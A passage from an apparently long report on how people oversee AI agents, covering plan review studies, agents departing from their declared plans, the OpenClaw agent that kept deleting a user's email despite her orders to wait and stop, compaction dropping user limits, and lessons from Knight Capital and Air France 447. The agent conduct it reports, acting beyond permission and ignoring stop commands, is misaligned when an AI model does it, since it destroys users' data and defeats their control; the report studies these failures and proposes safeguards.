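| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79 and 94 percent while success ranged from 0 to 98 percent, so participants could hardly tell which plans would work. The calibration scores don't fully show this. Participants were scored as judging well when they trusted the Japan plan, even though the assistant usually went on to choose an unsuitable itinerary, and as judging badly when they trusted the credit card plan, even though most runs succeeded.

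Editing the plan had mixed effects. In the currency task, it raised the success rate from zero to 10 percent among people who could not check the actions later, and to 13 percent among those who could. But it lowered the average quality of all three plans that were correct to begin with. In the alarm task, success fell from 95 to 75 percent when people could edit the plan but not check the actions. Checking the actions clearly helped only with the Japan trip, where it raised success from 6 to 23 percent among people with the original plan.

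Across all six tasks, 54 percent of runs succeeded with no involvement, 47 percent with editing alone, 53 percent with checking alone and 56 percent with both. None of these overall differences was statistically significant. Of 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended with a wrong result. In nearly all of these, the assistant either got a detail of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid action.

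GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and current agents would probably make far fewer of those slips. The participants also had no money of their own at stake, and nobody could change the plan once the assistant had started. The high trust in flawed plans is more likely to persist with newer models, because they write plans that look at least as convincing.

### Planning together in Magentic-UI

Some systems let people change the plan during the run as well. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Planning works as follows:

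1. If the request is unclear, the system asks a question about it.
2. It writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit directly or by sending a message.
3. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan.
4. During the run, the system repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan needs to change, the system drafts a new one and asks the user to approve it.

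The plan could have been a computer program, which would have been more flexible and precise, but many users could not have read it. Mozannar and colleagues expect effort spent on the plan to save effort later, partly because users know things the agent does not. If the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one can correct the plan in seconds.

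The system attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files. Working alone, it answered 30.3 percent correctly. It answered 51.9 percent correctly when a second language model played the user and had notes on each question, including a human-written plan for solving it. When the simulated user had no notes but ran on a stronger model, the system answered 42.6 percent correctly.

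These gains cannot be credited to planning alone. The simulated user also helped when the system got stuck, and answered the question itself if the system did not. The user with notes did this in 18 percent of tasks, which could account for much of the improvement.

In a study with 12 real users, participants often edited plans before the run, usually to add personal preferences, and several thought the system followed the plans faithfully. Ten also changed a plan during the run, with mixed success. One complained that the system seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Five found the plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step, which is also what went wrong in the currency plan.

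Later work looks at how people check and edit such plans. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how 12 new users verified Magentic-UI's work. The interface groups the agent's actions under the plan step they belong to, so users can compare the actions with the plan they approved. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) compares a standard plan editor with one that also lets people comment on a chosen part of the plan or restructure it at a high level. The added features might reduce the damage people do when they edit a good plan step by step.

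### Developers who rely on the plan

Experience should make an agent easier to predict. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that people who had never used an agent built their understanding of it from its results, because the interface gave few clear cues beforehand. A first-time user therefore has little basis for judging a plan. By contrast, one developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described a growing sense of what an agent usually gets right and wrong.

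Dhanorkar and colleagues recruited their 17 participants through professional contacts and referrals. All used agents for work at least once a week, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers interviewed each developer by video for about an hour, asking what they did before, during and after an agent's run. They then grouped the answers into themes over three rounds of analysis.

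When planning, developers questioned the agent about its proposals and sometimes wrote a crucial piece of code themselves to show what they wanted.

Five of the 17 relied on the plan again when they reviewed the finished work. They treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done and assumed that a good plan meant good code. One looked at the plan and the final result but said, "I don't care what it does in between". Another said that checking every step was impossible at the speed they needed to work.

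Before a run, the plan may be the best forecast available. Afterwards, the log is better evidence because it records what the agent actually did. The interviews show that some skilled developers still rely on the plan instead, but not how common this is. The researchers also did not compare the plans with the agents' logs, so they could not say how often developers were wrong to assume that an agent had followed its plan.

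### Three ways the prediction fails

A plan can be too vague to show what the agent will do. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about a plan for a program that would route a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent wrote code that always stopped at T. The developer wanted a setting for the length of the stop, which would also have fit the plan. More detail would have helped, but developers said they often did not know in advance how much an agent needed. Writing all of it down can also take longer than doing the task.

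Park and colleagues describe two easier ways to find the gaps in a request. Some developers list what the agent should not build as well as what it should. Others have several agents work on the plan and check where the agents disagree, because they often disagree about something the request left open.

An agent can also depart from a clear plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then carry them out in an ordinary agent loop that did not enforce them. A run counted as faithful if the agent completed every checkable step in the planned order, even if it took other actions in between. On three sets of tasks (household simulations, websites and software repair), only 12 to 45 percent of runs were faithful, depending on the model. On a fourth set, also of web tasks, the figure was 42 to 68 percent.

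In software repair, agents followed 13 to 26 percent of plans with four or five steps, but at most 4 percent of those with more than ten. All three models were small or openly available, so the most capable agents may do better. The test is also strict, since even a harmless swap of two steps counts as a failure. Two annotators who checked 100 runs agreed only modestly on whether the agent had followed its plan (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a supervisor may be unable to tell this from the log.

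Some departures from a plan are sensible. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix bugs, most of them under some version of a standard plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it and check the fix. One model, GPT-5 mini, often skipped the reproduction step on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Agents fixed some bugs only without the plan, because under the plan they wrote a faulty test and kept trying to satisfy it.

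Other departures are probably lapses. As error messages and file contents accumulate during a run, an agent can give the plan less attention or lose an instruction altogether. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, success rates improved. The developers Park and colleagues studied similarly kept the plan visible throughout the run.

A stronger remedy is software that hands the agent one planned step at a time. In the household tasks, Oota and colleagues raised one model's success rate from 48 to 84 percent by having software work through a plan of goals and subgoals in order. Such software makes the agent easier to predict, but it also enforces bad plans. Liu and colleagues found that a plan missing an important step could do more harm than no plan.

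Finally, conditions may differ from what the plan assumed, as when a product sells out or a website demands a login. A reviewer couldn't find these problems by reading the plan more closely, so the agent has to notice them during the run and replan. That is easier when the agent can tell whether it has succeeded. Magentic-UI replanned in 53 percent of tasks on WebGames, a set of browser puzzles that display a password once solved. Mozannar and colleagues explain that the agent keeps going until it has the password, whereas tasks such as GAIA's questions give no such signal.

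### One plan, four problems

The plan for the Japan trip shows what a reviewer can catch. In shortened form, it reads:

1. Draw up itineraries for 1 to 7 October that include seven sights, with the Nara deer park on 4 October.
2. Show the itineraries to the user and ask them to choose one.
3. Find and book hotels that cost no more than 10,000 yen a night.

The third problem in the table happened in the experiment, and the others are invented.

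| Problem | Type | Can the user catch it in the plan? | What would reveal it during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan puts the deer park on 5 October | Error in the plan | Yes, by comparing it with the request | The finished itinerary |
| The plan does not say whether the price limit is per room or per person | Vague plan | Yes, if the user notices the gap | The first list of hotel prices |
| The agent chooses an itinerary itself, and it is the wrong one | Departure from the plan | No, because the plan says to ask | The agent's choice, before it books anything |
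| Every hotel in Kyoto within the limit is full on 3 October | The world differs | Only if the user already knows | An empty search result |

The third problem also affected the hotel bookings, which the agent made to match the wrong itinerary. A user who checked only the plan would have approved it, and a user who checked only the final booking would have found the problem too late to avoid cancelling a week of hotels.

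The user cannot foresee which hotels will be full, but they can add a rule such as "if nothing is available within the limit, stop and ask me". Like the gas operators' morning agreement, this rule sets the response to a kind of problem in advance, so nobody has to predict the particular case, though it works only if the agent follows it.

### When review is worth the effort

Plan review can fix a bad plan or spoil a good one. Let q be the share of plans that are flawed, r the rise in the success rate when people edit a flawed plan, and d the drop when they edit a good one. Editing raises the overall success rate only if

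q × r > (1 − q) × d

In the experiment by He and colleagues, editing had a statistically significant effect on the results of only two tasks, exchanging currency and setting alarms. For people who could not check the actions later, r was 10 percentage points and d was 20, so editing would improve results overall only if more than two-thirds of plans were flawed. For those who could, r was 13 points and d was 7, so the threshold drops to about one-third. Two tasks are too few for a general estimate, but the difference makes sense because people who watch the run have a chance to repair the damage from a bad edit.

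People who edited plans also reported more mental demand and frustration. The researchers had expected the study to take 30 minutes, and they paid the group that did both jobs for an extra 10. That group's success rate was 2 percentage points higher than with no involvement, or about one more correct task for every 80 minutes, and this gain may be due to chance.

Reviewing a plan is more worthwhile when a failed run would waste a lot of time. Suppose a developer needs 3 minutes to read a plan, and a failed run wastes 30. The developer recovers the reading time if review prevents one failed run for every ten plans read. Correcting an agent partway through can take almost as much time as starting again. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that such corrections didn't work, so the developer would stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and restart.

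Replanning during the run takes the user's attention as well as time. The agent has to wait until the user returns, and three of Magentic-UI's test users disliked having to approve changes they had just requested. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

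For the Japan trip, the most useful milestone is just before the agent books the hotels. By then, the user can see the chosen itinerary, the available rooms and their prices. Approval at that point is still feedforward control, but the user has to predict only the booking. Changing the itinerary also still costs almost nothing.

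## An email agent that deleted messages faster than its user could stop it

In February 2026, Summer Yue told an AI agent to wait for her approval before deleting any of her email. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She ran the agent, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw, on a Mac mini and could message it from her phone. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced her posts about the incident.

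Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting mail anyway. Her screenshot of its commands shows one that searched the inbox for up to 20 messages and another with a comment describing a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February unless it was on a keep list.

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop and not do anything at 6:02, and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she had killed all the processes on the machine.

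Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a machine-written summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. The agent's comment referred to trashing the mail, so Yue may have recovered some of it.

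### Why the phone messages failed

OpenClaw's harness checks incoming messages against a list of stop phrases and aborts the run if one matches. A plain "stop" was already on the list, according to readers cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, but Yue's wording apparently was not. The version numbered for the day after her post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to release notes from OpenClaw (2026). The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything", so three of her four messages would now end the run.

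A message that matches no stop phrase goes to the model as ordinary text. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the model now sees such a message by default before its next decision, once any running tools have finished. In an older copy of the documentation, hosted by openskynet, the default is "collect", which holds new messages until the current run ends. Yue's settings are unknown. If she was using "collect", the model may not have received her orders while it was deleting mail, in which case it did not ignore them.

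### How compaction can lose an instruction

Yue concluded that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. Her posts do not include the agent's internal record, which could confirm this.

Context compaction shortens an agent's record when it grows too long, and Codex's harness also does this. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes a common method: the harness replaces older conversation with a summary and keeps recent messages intact. Compaction usually starts when the record reaches a set share of the model's context limit. The default is 90 percent in Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

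In a task like Yue's, it would work as follows:

1. The user's request enters the record, including the condition to wait.
2. Every email the agent reads adds more text after it.
3. As the record nears the limit, a model summarises the older part, which by now includes the request.
4. The agent continues from the summary and the most recent messages.

The summary is meant to let the work continue, so it tends to cover the goal, the progress so far and the next step. A summary that includes the goal, "Clean up the inbox", can still read well without "Wait for my approval", which restricts how the agent does the work.

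Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation with an openly available model and a simulated inbox. The agent had tools to list, read and delete emails, and an instruction not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email without approval before compaction. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

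The condition remained in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). The sessions came from 20 random starts, each continued in five ways, so they are not fully independent. Still, the experiment makes Yue's diagnosis quite plausible. The diagnosis is not certain, because the agent sometimes broke the condition even when its summary had kept it.

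The summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept an average of 17 percent of such conditions across a larger set of conversations, research tasks and tool-using sessions. They lost fewer conditions when the record was shorter. Conditions stated late in the record usually survived more often than those stated early, and labelling a condition as important helped somewhat.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) separated the effect of a missing rule from that of a long record. None of seven models broke a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, while the rule was visible. After the record was compacted into a summary, they broke it in 30 percent of runs. One model also obeyed the rule throughout a long, unsummarised record. When a summary omitted the rule, the model broke it in 60 percent of runs, and in none once Chen put the rule back. Chen deliberately used very short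 summaries, so the 30 percent figure may be too high for ordinary use. Summaries limited to 300 words kept 88 percent of the rules, compared with 23 percent for those limited to 15 words.

The choice of model to write the summary affected rule-breaking more than the choice of model to act on it. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when GLM-5.1 had also written the summary, and in 53 percent when a DeepSeek model had written it. Testing how well an agent obeys its instructions can therefore miss the summarizing model's failure to preserve them.

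Yue's own trial had a similar gap, because her test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The same workflow had worked there for weeks, but that was no evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", but the software was partly to blame, because nothing in the posted exchange warned her that the condition had been lost.

In ECOM's terms (an interpretation, since neither Yue nor these researchers use the model), Yue set a goal and a limit at the targeting layer, but only the goal reached the layers below after compaction. Those layers still worked competently towards the goal, as the agent had a plan with a keep list, chose one batch after another and carried out the commands. Yue still wanted the limit, so this failure differs from the motorway example, in which the cruise control kept a target that its driver had dropped.

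### What a slow stop costs

COCOM's time relation shows whether a person has enough time to respond. A related calculation estimates how much damage an agent does in the meantime. If an agent takes harmful actions at a steady rate r, then

loss ≈ r × (D<sub>N</sub> + D<sub>J</sub> + D<sub>S</sub> + D<sub>E</sub>)

The four delays are the times the supervisor takes to notice the problem (D<sub>N</sub>), judge that it calls for a stop (D<sub>J</sub>) and send the stop (D<sub>S</sub>), and the time the stop takes to work (D<sub>E</sub>).

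Suppose an email agent deletes 2 messages a second. This rate and most of the delays in the table are assumed. Yue's timestamps give only a rough guide to two of the delays, the minute between her question and her first order to stop, and the two more minutes of failed orders. The first column adds an assumed minute for reaching the computer.

| Delay | Phone messages fail, user runs to the computer | First stop message works | User is away for an hour, then the first stop works |
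|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 60 s | 60 s | 3,600 s |
| Judging | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Sending | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Taking effect | 180 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 305 s | 130 s | 3,670 s |
| Emails deleted | 610 | 260 | 7,340 |

In the first case, the largest delay is the wait for the stop to take effect, which accounts for 59 percent of the loss. A working stop command would have saved 350 emails, but the agent would still have deleted 260, nearly all of them while the user was noticing and judging. For a user who is away, noticing accounts for 98 percent of the loss, so a faster stop button would make almost no difference.

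Slowing the agent reduces the loss in every column, because the deletion rate multiplies all four delays. At one deletion every ten seconds, the second user would lose 13 emails.

The formula assumes that every action does about the same harm. It is of little use when a single action does all the harm, as when an agent deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds. No supervisor could have gotten through even the first delay before the deletion finished.

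### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Tempo mismatches between software and the people overseeing it occurred before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

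The software was a router, which split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until it had filled the original. A few days earlier, a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so some of the morning's orders activated it.

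The old function used to stop when an order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders for shares that the customers already had. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were filled, but this feedback no longer reached the router's control loop.

The router produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares from 212 customer orders, an average of almost 1,500 trades a second. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on the unwanted shares, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

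Between 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, a system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no alarm, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

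Knight's technology staff then tried to find the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old function on those servers too.

Yue knew what she wanted to stop but had no way to stop it from her phone. At Knight, the costliest delay seems to have been in judging the situation, although the SEC does not time each step. The staff looked for the cause first. They needed to know the cause to repair the router, but to disconnect it they only needed to know that something was wrong. The SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

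An automatic limit would have worked without anyone diagnosing the problem. The account that filled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had grown evenly, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

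### Remedies at each layer

The table sorts the main remedies by ECOM's layers and applies them to an email agent. Some could reasonably go on a neighbouring layer.

| Layer | Remedy | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Keep the user's limits outside the text that compaction rewrites | The agent is less likely to start deleting | Old limits stay in force until somebody removes them |
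| Monitoring | Pause automatically after a set number of deletions | The pause does not depend on the user noticing | Work waits for the user, often for no good reason |
| Regulating | Move mail to a holding folder and delete it days later | A late stop still saves the mail | Storage and review time, and no help with actions such as sending |
| Tracking | Limit the number of deletions per minute | Every second of delay costs less | Longer runs |
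| Tracking | Let the harness stop the run without consulting the model | The stop takes effect sooner | Half-finished work and accidental stops |

Preserving a user's limits through compaction takes little extra computation. Chen reinserted the rule after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens (word fragments) to the record and brought violations back to zero. Wang and colleagues had a small second model read the user's messages, list any conditions and attach the list to the summary, which preserved over 90 percent of the conditions. OpenClaw also has a memory file that survives compaction, and Tom's Hardware reports that the agent wrote Yue's rule into it after the incident.

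Another approach is to shorten the record without rewriting it, by replacing old tool results with placeholders. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting causes the loss, and notes that placeholders did as well as summaries on a set of coding problems, at lower cost. That comparison measured how many problems were solved, not whether the user's limits were preserved. Placeholders probably would preserve them, since they leave the user's own words unchanged.

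An agent can violate a written limit even when it can read it. When Wang and colleagues restated the condition immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. The harness can provide a stronger guarantee by withholding the delete tool until the user approves a list, though this requires one more approval.

A way to stop an agent has to work for a user who is alarmed and typing on a phone. OpenClaw accepts its stop phrases only as complete messages, presumably so that the word "stop" in an ordinary sentence does not end a run, but a user in a hurry may not remember the phrases. In OpenClaw's "interrupt" setting, any new message aborts the current run. Yue's question at 6:00 would therefore have stopped the agent, but a harmless question would also end a run. GitHub's Copilot agent uses Esc for a gradual intervention and Ctrl+C for a hard stop, so users do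 not have to remember a phrase, but they need a keyboard.

Even a hard stop can leave the agent's background processes running. Under OpenClaw's instructions, the user stops these by asking the agent to run the command that kills them, so this part of the stop still depends on the model.

Compaction would be a sensible time to pause the agent automatically. The harness can detect when it happens and could show the user which limits the summary contains before the agent continues. A long run might involve several of these pauses, and users would probably start to click through them, as they do with permission prompts.

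### Does slowing an agent defeat its purpose?

People use agents largely because they are fast and need little attention. Goldman quotes an enthusiast whose agent did eight hours of work overnight, and a consultant, Breeanna Whitehead, who sees people "micromanage every output" and then wonder why AI feels like more work. A user who has to watch an agent delete mail at human speed gains little over deleting it themselves.

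The objection is strong against slowing everything, but weaker against slowing only the harmful step. Much of an email agent's work is reading and sorting, which can run at full speed. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so blocking deletion would not have prevented anything she wanted at that stage.

When the user does want the mail deleted, the right remedy depends on whether anybody is watching. If the harness allows 10 deletions a minute, a user who stops the agent after 130 seconds loses about 22 emails instead of 260, but one who sleeps for eight hours could lose 4,800. The rate limit causes little inconvenience overnight, but it also gives little protection. A pause after 20 deletions protects the sleeping user much better, but it leaves the agent idle until morning.

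A holding folder suits overnight work best because the agent can finish and the user can still reverse the result. Checking 4,800 emails at one second each would take 80 minutes, so most people would only skim the folder and rely on noticing a missing message before the final deletion. That is a weakness, but a much smaller one than letting the agent permanently delete the emails right away.

Knight could not have used a holding folder for trades, and slowing its router to a speed that people could follow would have ruined the business. The SEC faulted the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check can run as fast as the router. On a normal day, its only significant drawback is an occasional false alarm that halts good trades.

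## Taking back control after automation fails

After a machine stops, somebody may still have to steer around an obstacle, land an aircraft or complete a half-written program, often at short notice. In ECOM's terms, that person takes over a lower layer that the machine has been running. To do so, they have to notice that they need to take over, know the current state of the process, have the skill to control it, and have enough time.

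*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why automation undermines all of these. The central irony is that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves those same operators with the tasks that were too difficult to automate.

### What operators lose by watching

When an experienced operator moves a plant from one output level to another, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Manual skills fade without use, especially the sense of when and how strongly to act, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice. They have to wait for feedback where they once used feedforward, and if the feedback looks wrong, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their own action.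 People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but lack of practice has left them with less.

Operators need time to learn the current state of a process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were forming predictions and decisions that would be useful later, which a list of readings does not provide. An operator who has to act within seconds must do so with minimal information.

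Operators may also struggle to notice that automation has failed. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not reliably keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

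*How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) describes car models in which a steering-wheel symbol changes from green to grey when the automated steering stops working properly. If no sound accompanies the change, a driver who is watching the road, as they should be, may not notice the failure until the car drifts.

### The Chalmers driving experiments

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars used a test track near Gothenburg to study how drivers take over from automation. A test driver simulated the automation by controlling the car from the back seat with a hidden steering wheel and pedals. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports two of the experiments.

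In one experiment, 76 drivers supervised an assisted car for 30 minutes. The car steered and kept its speed, but the drivers remained responsible for safety. Then the car ahead changed lane and revealed a stuffed garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car. The assisted car did not brake, swerve or warn the driver. 28 percent of the drivers responded late or not at all, and crashed.

In the other study, 17 drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. Five to seven seconds before road works marked with cones came into view, the car asked them to take over. All of them did so and steered through without hitting a cone, both after 4.5 minutes of automated driving and after 14 minutes. The main difference was that, after the longer period, four drivers needed more than one attempt to switch off the automation.

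If these 17 drivers had each faced a 28 percent risk, the chance of no crashes would have been about 0.4 percent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the experiments differed in much more than the warning. The obstacle was a surprise, while the drivers who encountered road works had already practised that scenario, which did not require an emergency manoeuvre. One group also had to supervise throughout, while the other could ignore the road until the car signalled for them to take over.

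In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) made a closer comparison by putting 48 other drivers in the balloon-car situation, again after 30 minutes. The table includes all three experiments.

| Drivers | Role before the event | Event | Warning | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | Supervising assisted driving | Unexpected obstacle | None | 28% |
| 17 | Playing a game during automated driving | Practised road works | 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone | None |
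| 15 | Steering, with adaptive cruise control | Unexpected obstacle | None | None |
| 17 | Free to do other things during automated driving | Unexpected obstacle | 9 seconds before the obstacle | None |
| 16 | Free to do other things during automated driving | Unexpected obstacle | 18 seconds before the obstacle | None |

The drivers using cruise control had no warning either, yet all of them avoided the obstacle, so a missing warning cannot fully explain the crashes in the first experiment. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the later drivers knew they were responsible for avoiding the obstacle. Those using cruise control had been steering all along, and those in the automated car had pressed two buttons to take over and heard a voice say "Drive the car".

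The supervising drivers had no such signal. They were looking at the road, and all but one showed surprise, so most apparently saw the obstacle. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to avoid it, even though the researchers had told them about its limits beforehand. Making drivers keep their hands on the wheel did not help. In ECOM's terms (which these studies do not use), they noticed the hazard but did not realize that they had to take over the steering loop.

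The 33 drivers who received a warning in the third experiment took an average of 2.7 seconds to put a hand on the wheel and about 5 seconds to switch the automation off. Three of those warned 18 seconds ahead needed 10 seconds or more. One of them was using a phone and a notebook with both feet up on the seat. If these three had been in the 9-second group, they would probably have reacted too late, so that group's perfect record was partly due to chance. The longer warning also gave drivers more time to look around. In the 18-second group, 12 of 16 saw the obstacle before the car ahead moved aside, compared with 6 of 17 in the 9-second group.

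The third experiment ran separately from the first, and all the drivers worked for Volvo and met no other traffic. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues) reports that every driver switched the automation off within 10 seconds of a take-over request. This finding supports the experiments' timings but not their crash rates.

### Air France Flight 447

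On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected but never worked out what the aircraft was doing. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, does not use ECOM, so the division into layers is again an interpretation.

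The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, the speed shown on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the protections that normally prevent a stall stopped working. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

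The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. After 46 seconds, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot applied full thrust but kept raising the nose. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then descended. It was falling at 10,000 feet a minute by the time the captain returned, 97 seconds after the disconnection. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

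**Tracking.** Holding the aircraft level by hand should have required only moderate inputs, mostly to keep the wings level, because the remaining flight controls almost maintained level flight on their own. But the co-pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, where the margin is wider, and in exercises where they expected the stall warning.

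**Regulating.** The other co-pilot saw the climb and told the pilot flying to descend. The BEA found this instruction imprecise because it gave no firm objective, such as an altitude or a nose angle. The crew therefore gave tracking no clear target value, but the flight director may have supplied one. Its guidance bars had disappeared and then came back in a mode that commanded a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The investigators think the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars without realising that their mode had changed.

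**Monitoring.** The crew knew within 11 seconds that they had lost the speed readings, but they did not connect this with the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft's messages listed consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, but not the blocked probes or rejected speed measurements that caused them. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, in which case raising the nose would have seemed sensible.

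The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell below about 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying finally lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. This made it harder for the captain in particular to see what was happening.

The captain also had no usable account of what had happened. One co-pilot told him that they had lost control and "tried everything". He needed to ask about the sequence of events to diagnose the problem, but had no time. The investigators thought that by about two minutes after the disconnection, only a very purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered.

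The BEA concluded that the crew lost its understanding of the situation before it lost physical control. More practice in hand flying might have prevented the first steep climb, but the crew still would not have known why so many systems had failed at once. The account of what the pilots believed is partly inferred from recordings, but crews in earlier incidents had also doubted their stall warnings, so the problem was not unique to these three pilots.

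The co-pilots had practised losing their speed readings in a simulator only months before. They knew the scenario, so the exercise had none of the surprise of the real failure, and it had few of the confusing messages. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate unknown faults, and that training for them should therefore teach general strategies.

### A developer inherits an agent's work

Suppose a coding agent is moving an online shop's customer accounts to a new login system. After 40 minutes it stops, having changed 23 files. Some tests fail, and the developer has to decide what to do next.

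Unlike a driver or pilot, a developer taking over from a coding agent can usually leave the work as it is. If the agent's changes are on a separate copy of the code, nothing gets worse while she reads them, and the time available, in COCOM's terms, may be hours or days. Bainbridge similarly distinguished processes that people can simply shut down from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that somebody has to stabilise.

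But she needs longer than a driver to rebuild her picture of the current state, much like the plant operator who came in half an hour early. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters on the road ahead. The 23 files show what the agent changed, but not what it tried and abandoned, which assumptions it made, or which changes depend on each other.

Sometimes she cannot pause. If the agent has converted half the live customer accounts, some customers may be unable to log in. She then has to stabilise the shop before she understands the whole problem, perhaps by sending everyone back to the old login system. A team can prepare by writing and rehearsing that step. Bainbridge similarly recommends well-practised manual responses that "buy time" in failures slow enough to allow them.

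The developer may also lack the skill to finish the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's ironies to agents and points to developers who struggle to fix even simple problems in code they did not write. Experts are also at risk when they work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer has an agent write in an unfamiliar language. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. The same could happen in software if new programmers start with agents, but the comparison with plants cannot show how fast or how far skills would decline.

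### Undo, checkpoint, report or practise?

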